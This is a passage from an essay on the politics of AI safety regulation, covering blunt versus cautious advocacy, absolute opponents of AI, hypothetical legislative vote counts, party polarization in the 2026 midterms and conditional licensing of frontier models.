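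*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to another of Leicht's essays, argues that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway and that safety advocates should join and steer it. Leicht answered that he also expects the movement but doubts that safety advocates could steer it precisely enough. He thinks they might have just enough influence to tie their cause to bad policies, but not enough to fix those policies.

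Congress could settle much of this if it had to shorten a single bill covering jobs, children and frontier models to get it passed. Leicht's fear would look justified if legislators cut the testing rules first, and exaggerated if those who backed the bill for its child-safety provisions fought to keep the testing rules too.

### Speaking bluntly

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks safety advocates have failed partly because they hide what they believe. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The strongest warning they gave was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

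Soares also argues that a modest proposal can make a grave warning sound insincere. He had advised the drafters of California's SB 1047 to say plainly that AI threatened humanity with extinction and to propose rules strong enough to match. They chose a milder bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed. A friend of Soares who helped draft it thought an even milder bill might have passed, but Soares concluded that politicians had seen it as ordinary regulation of a young industry, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for much more than annual reports.

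He admits that the veto fits both explanations. The weaker SB 53 became law a year later, which favors his friend's explanation. But a blunt warning had more effect in Washington in 2026. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Soares had quoted as saying that regulation would hold America back in its race with China, was one of the senators who started work on a safety bill after Jacob Coxon's warning. Coxon's inside knowledge and the attack on Hugging Face probably helped too, so the warning's bluntness may not be the only reason it was effective.

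Soares's other evidence is the reception of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. This count is more useful than endorsements alone because it includes refusals, and people who dislike a book rarely endorse it. He also says members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so in public.

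An advocate who follows Soares's advice to be blunt may alarm people without persuading them that AI is wrong in itself. Soares also says that his advice is about frank content, and that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

But politicians may not preserve that difference. *Artificial Debates*, an essay on populism and AI, predicts that an opportunist will turn public worry into a simple demand to ban AI. That slogan is easier to repeat than a plan for independent testing, just as "build a wall" was easier to repeat than a managed immigration policy. Before that happens, advocates could test Soares's advice by giving randomly chosen voters or legislators either a blunt or a cautious case for the same testing bill and comparing how many support it.

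### A testing bill or nothing

The studies described earlier found that moral conviction makes people somewhat less willing to compromise, which could sometimes defeat a safety law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45% of voters back a bill that requires testing, 15% will accept only a ban on frontier AI, and 40% want no rules. If a legislature of 100 members divides the same way and the 15 who want a ban vote against the bill, it fails by 45 votes to 55.

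| How members vote | For | Against | Simple majority | 60 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 reject partial steps and vote no | 45 | 55 | Fails | Fails |
| The 15 abstain | 45 | 40 | Passes | Fails |
| The 15 accept the bill as a first step | 60 | 40 | Passes | Passes |
| The 15 vote no, but 10 who wanted no rules back testing to avoid a ban | 55 | 45 | Passes | Fails |

In the first row, people who want the strictest rules and people who want none together defeat the bill, although 60% of voters want some restriction. If six of the 15 who want the strictest rules accepted the bill, it would pass by 51 to 49. But the US Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so the bill would need all 15 there.

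The last row shows how absolute opponents could help a bill they vote against. Protest researchers call this a radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look attractive. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain. She said the group angered the public by blocking roads but drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. She also warned that violence can discredit a whole movement.

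In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht doubts the effect will work for AI, because it needs moderates who want a gentler version of the same thing. Moderate Democrats instead denounced the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium within hours. A politician can attack an unpopular ban to show that he isn't against technology, and then do nothing about safety.

Four months later, a Republican and a Democrat introduced a moderate alternative, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April changed the debate more than the moratorium did, so the moratorium shouldn't get credit for the bill. But moderates who now want to look reasonable have a bill to support.

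Leicht also thinks some compromises are worse than nothing. A pause that bound only the United States would drive chips, money and researchers to countries with fewer safeguards, and he expects a hurried Congress to pass that version and leave an international treaty for later. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that national security officials would resist a pause that bound only America, and that the president would either veto it or seek an international one. Leicht thinks this prediction is too specific to rely on. Testing rules are less likely to drive development abroad, because companies can comply with them without stopping or moving.

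None of the safety bills described earlier failed because people who wanted a ban voted no, so the first row of the table is still hypothetical. There are signs of the attitude behind it, though. Faiz Shakir, a Sanders adviser, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause.

To find out how many people who want an AI ban would reject partial laws, pollsters could ask people whether they want a ban on frontier AI, then ask those who do how they would vote on a testing bill if a ban were not an option. If most would vote for the bill, absolute opposition poses little danger to partial laws.

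### Who stays in the discussion

Critics can also affect a law before anyone votes, by helping to write it or by staying away. Oldemburgo de Mello, in the essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, and Inzlicht, who published it, worry that people who reject AI absolutely leave the discussions in which others decide the rules. Inzlicht also complains that people sometimes refuse to examine their strong opinions about AI. Somebody must work out which tests a model should pass, and a person who thinks no result could justify the model has little reason to help.

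The grading task somewhat supports this view. People who moralized AI used it less, so they may know less about what current models can do. If an artist testifies that chatbots can't write a working program, when they now write most of the leading companies' code, a legislator can easily ignore her better points. In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable, but questions whether it is.

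A critic can reply that companies are the bigger obstacle. Developers can refuse to disclose information and pay lobbyists to weaken a bill, and super PACs with industry money spent millions against Alex Bores after he co-wrote a safety law. An illustrator who declines to join an advisory panel has no comparable power. Even a critic who attends every meeting can't make a company slow down if the law doesn't require it.

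The reply seems right about who has more power over current bills. Companies don't always obstruct, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, but in these cases a company's position has mattered more than the absence of any group of critics. That absence could still lead to weaker laws. If the strictest critics stay out of the drafting, the companies' main opponents in that process will be safety groups that already accept frontier AI in principle.

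Absolute critics also may not withdraw from politics. People with stronger moral convictions generally engage in more activism, and someone who refuses to use a chatbot can still testify for a ban. Researchers could test this by inviting people with known moralization scores to a public consultation on testing rules, then comparing who comes, who stays and whose suggestions the drafters adopt.

### Would AI divide the parties?

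An issue becomes polarized when voters' opinions start to follow their party. Prominent politicians take opposite sides, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the issue, such as who funds their campaigns. Voters who haven't thought much about it follow the politicians they trust. Eventually people's views on the issue show which party they support, and a politician who breaks with the party risks losing the next primary.

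Moral conviction can make partisan division harder to undo, because people with strong convictions keep their distance from those who disagree. But it doesn't have to cause that division. Americans, for example, came to condemn smoking without splitting along party lines.

Climate policy, by contrast, became more partisan. In 2008, both main presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a national cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits. The next year, only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to create one, and the bill never came to a vote in the Senate. Democrats passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and a Republican Congress cut many of them in 2025. Congress can still pass climate laws when the parties are divided, but companies can't count on those laws to last.

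Campaigners draw opposite lessons from this history. Rogers thinks climate groups united people with different complaints, such as traffic fumes and rising seas, because they agreed on one goal, slowing and reversing warming. Critics of AI have no such goal. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid the polarization seen over climate "at all costs".

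AI still worries both parties. In September 2026, Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon spoke at the same anti-AI event in Washington. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

On data centers, though, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. NOTUS reported that most Republican candidates supported AI and its economic opportunities, while many Democrats campaigned on energy costs. The polls described earlier suggest that voters' views have also diverged by party since 2025. Bruce Schneier wrote in March, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, that local opposition to data centers included both progressives and Trump supporters, but that it might become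 a national movement aligned with one side and divide Trump's coalition. Humans First, which began as an alliance of left and right, split within weeks.

President Trump's position may push Republican voters further. In September he dismissed the alarm about AI as a "hoax". The conservative columnist Josh Hammer praised him for it in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), comparing the alarm to the Salem witch trials and COVID-19 lockdowns. He points out that majorities have been badly wrong before, as when eugenics was popular, and argues that a leader's job is sometimes to resist them.

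Hammer's warning against treating polls as proof of danger is fair, but his evidence of a sudden panic is weak. He contrasts a 2025 poll about data centers with a 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The questions are too different for the two polls to show a change. The heads of leading AI companies share the fear, which Hammer attributes to terrible marketing. He accepts that some regulation is necessary, so even he leaves room for a narrow safety law.

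Calling people hysterical may also deepen the division he describes. A Republican who wants models tested may keep quiet if his party treats the idea as a hoax, and a Democrat may support testing more strongly for the same reason.

One experiment offers some reassurance about polarization. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed some of them competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives changed which policies people wanted, but made them less likely to take political action or support the most extreme petitions. That is the opposite of the effect McCoy's strategy assumes political messages will have. But the narratives were about economics and people saw them in a single survey, which is very different from hearing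 party leaders fight over AI for years.

Polarization would be especially damaging to safety rules over the next two years. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. So a bill with only Democratic support would almost certainly fail.

Republicans may draw their own conclusions from the midterms. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when Newsweek published its count, 13 had booster scores, but that means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. A better indicator will be how many Republicans sponsor the FRONTIER Act if its supporters reintroduce it in 2027. Pollsters could also describe the same testing rule to all respondents and vary only the party of its sponsor. If Republicans' support collapsed when the sponsor was a Democrat, AI would be well on its way to becoming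 as partisan an issue as climate change.

### When the safeguards work

Many safety rules restrict a model until its developer shows that it is safe enough. People who oppose AI under any conditions can support such a rule as long as no model passes, but the first model to pass would divide them from the rule's other supporters.

Suppose Illinois replaced its ban on AI therapists with a rule allowing any chatbot that did well in clinical trials. Ruth and Daniel would both be content while every chatbot failed. Once a chatbot passed, Ruth would accept it and still want trials for the next one. Daniel would feel that the state had approved something morally wrong, and might campaign against the rule he had previously tolerated.

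The same thing could happen to a licensing law for frontier AI. In the invented legislature, 60 members might support the law at first, including 15 who wanted a ban and saw the law as the closest they could get. When the agency licensed a model, those 15 could turn against the law for allowing too much. The 40 who never wanted rules would say that the good test results proved them right. Only 45 members would be left to defend the law, even though it would still matter because the next model might be much more dangerous.

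The agency might instead give in to absolute opponents and approve nothing, whatever the tests showed. Developers spend money on safeguards partly so they can release products. If good test results never led to approval, they would have less reason to pay for safeguards and more reason to move abroad or lobby for repeal. Europe came close to this when it let countries ban GM crops that had passed its scientific assessment.

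These dangers are smaller than they may sound. Few people who give absolute answers in surveys seem to hold to them in every case, so many of the 15% might accept a licensed model after it has been in use for a while. A law also stays in force unless it is repealed, and members who think it too weak may not vote with members who think it too strict to repeal it. Finally, absolute opponents couldn't keep a pause going alone. If the evidence satisfied the 45, they and the 40 would easily outvote the 15.

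Absolute opponents may be useful when the evidence is doubtful. A company with billions of dollars at stake will press the agency to approve its model early, and most voters won't read the test results. People who distrust every approval have a strong motive to check it for mistakes. But this would help only if they criticized the tests accurately, which critics who refuse to engage with the technology may be unable to do.

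The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill's condition for lifting its moratorium is so vague that someone who wanted the moratorium to last forever could always say AI hadn't met it. A law could instead specify the tests in advance and apply them to each model separately. After one model was approved, the next would still have to be tested, so people like Ruth would still have a testing requirement to defend.

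Nobody has yet seen how absolute opponents react when a frontier model passes its safety tests and is approved under a conditional law. Researchers could approximate this situation in a survey by asking people whether they support licensing, telling a random half that independent testers had found the newest model safe and the agency had approved it, and then asking everyone again. If support fell mainly among absolute opponents, legislators could estimate how many early supporters the law would lose.
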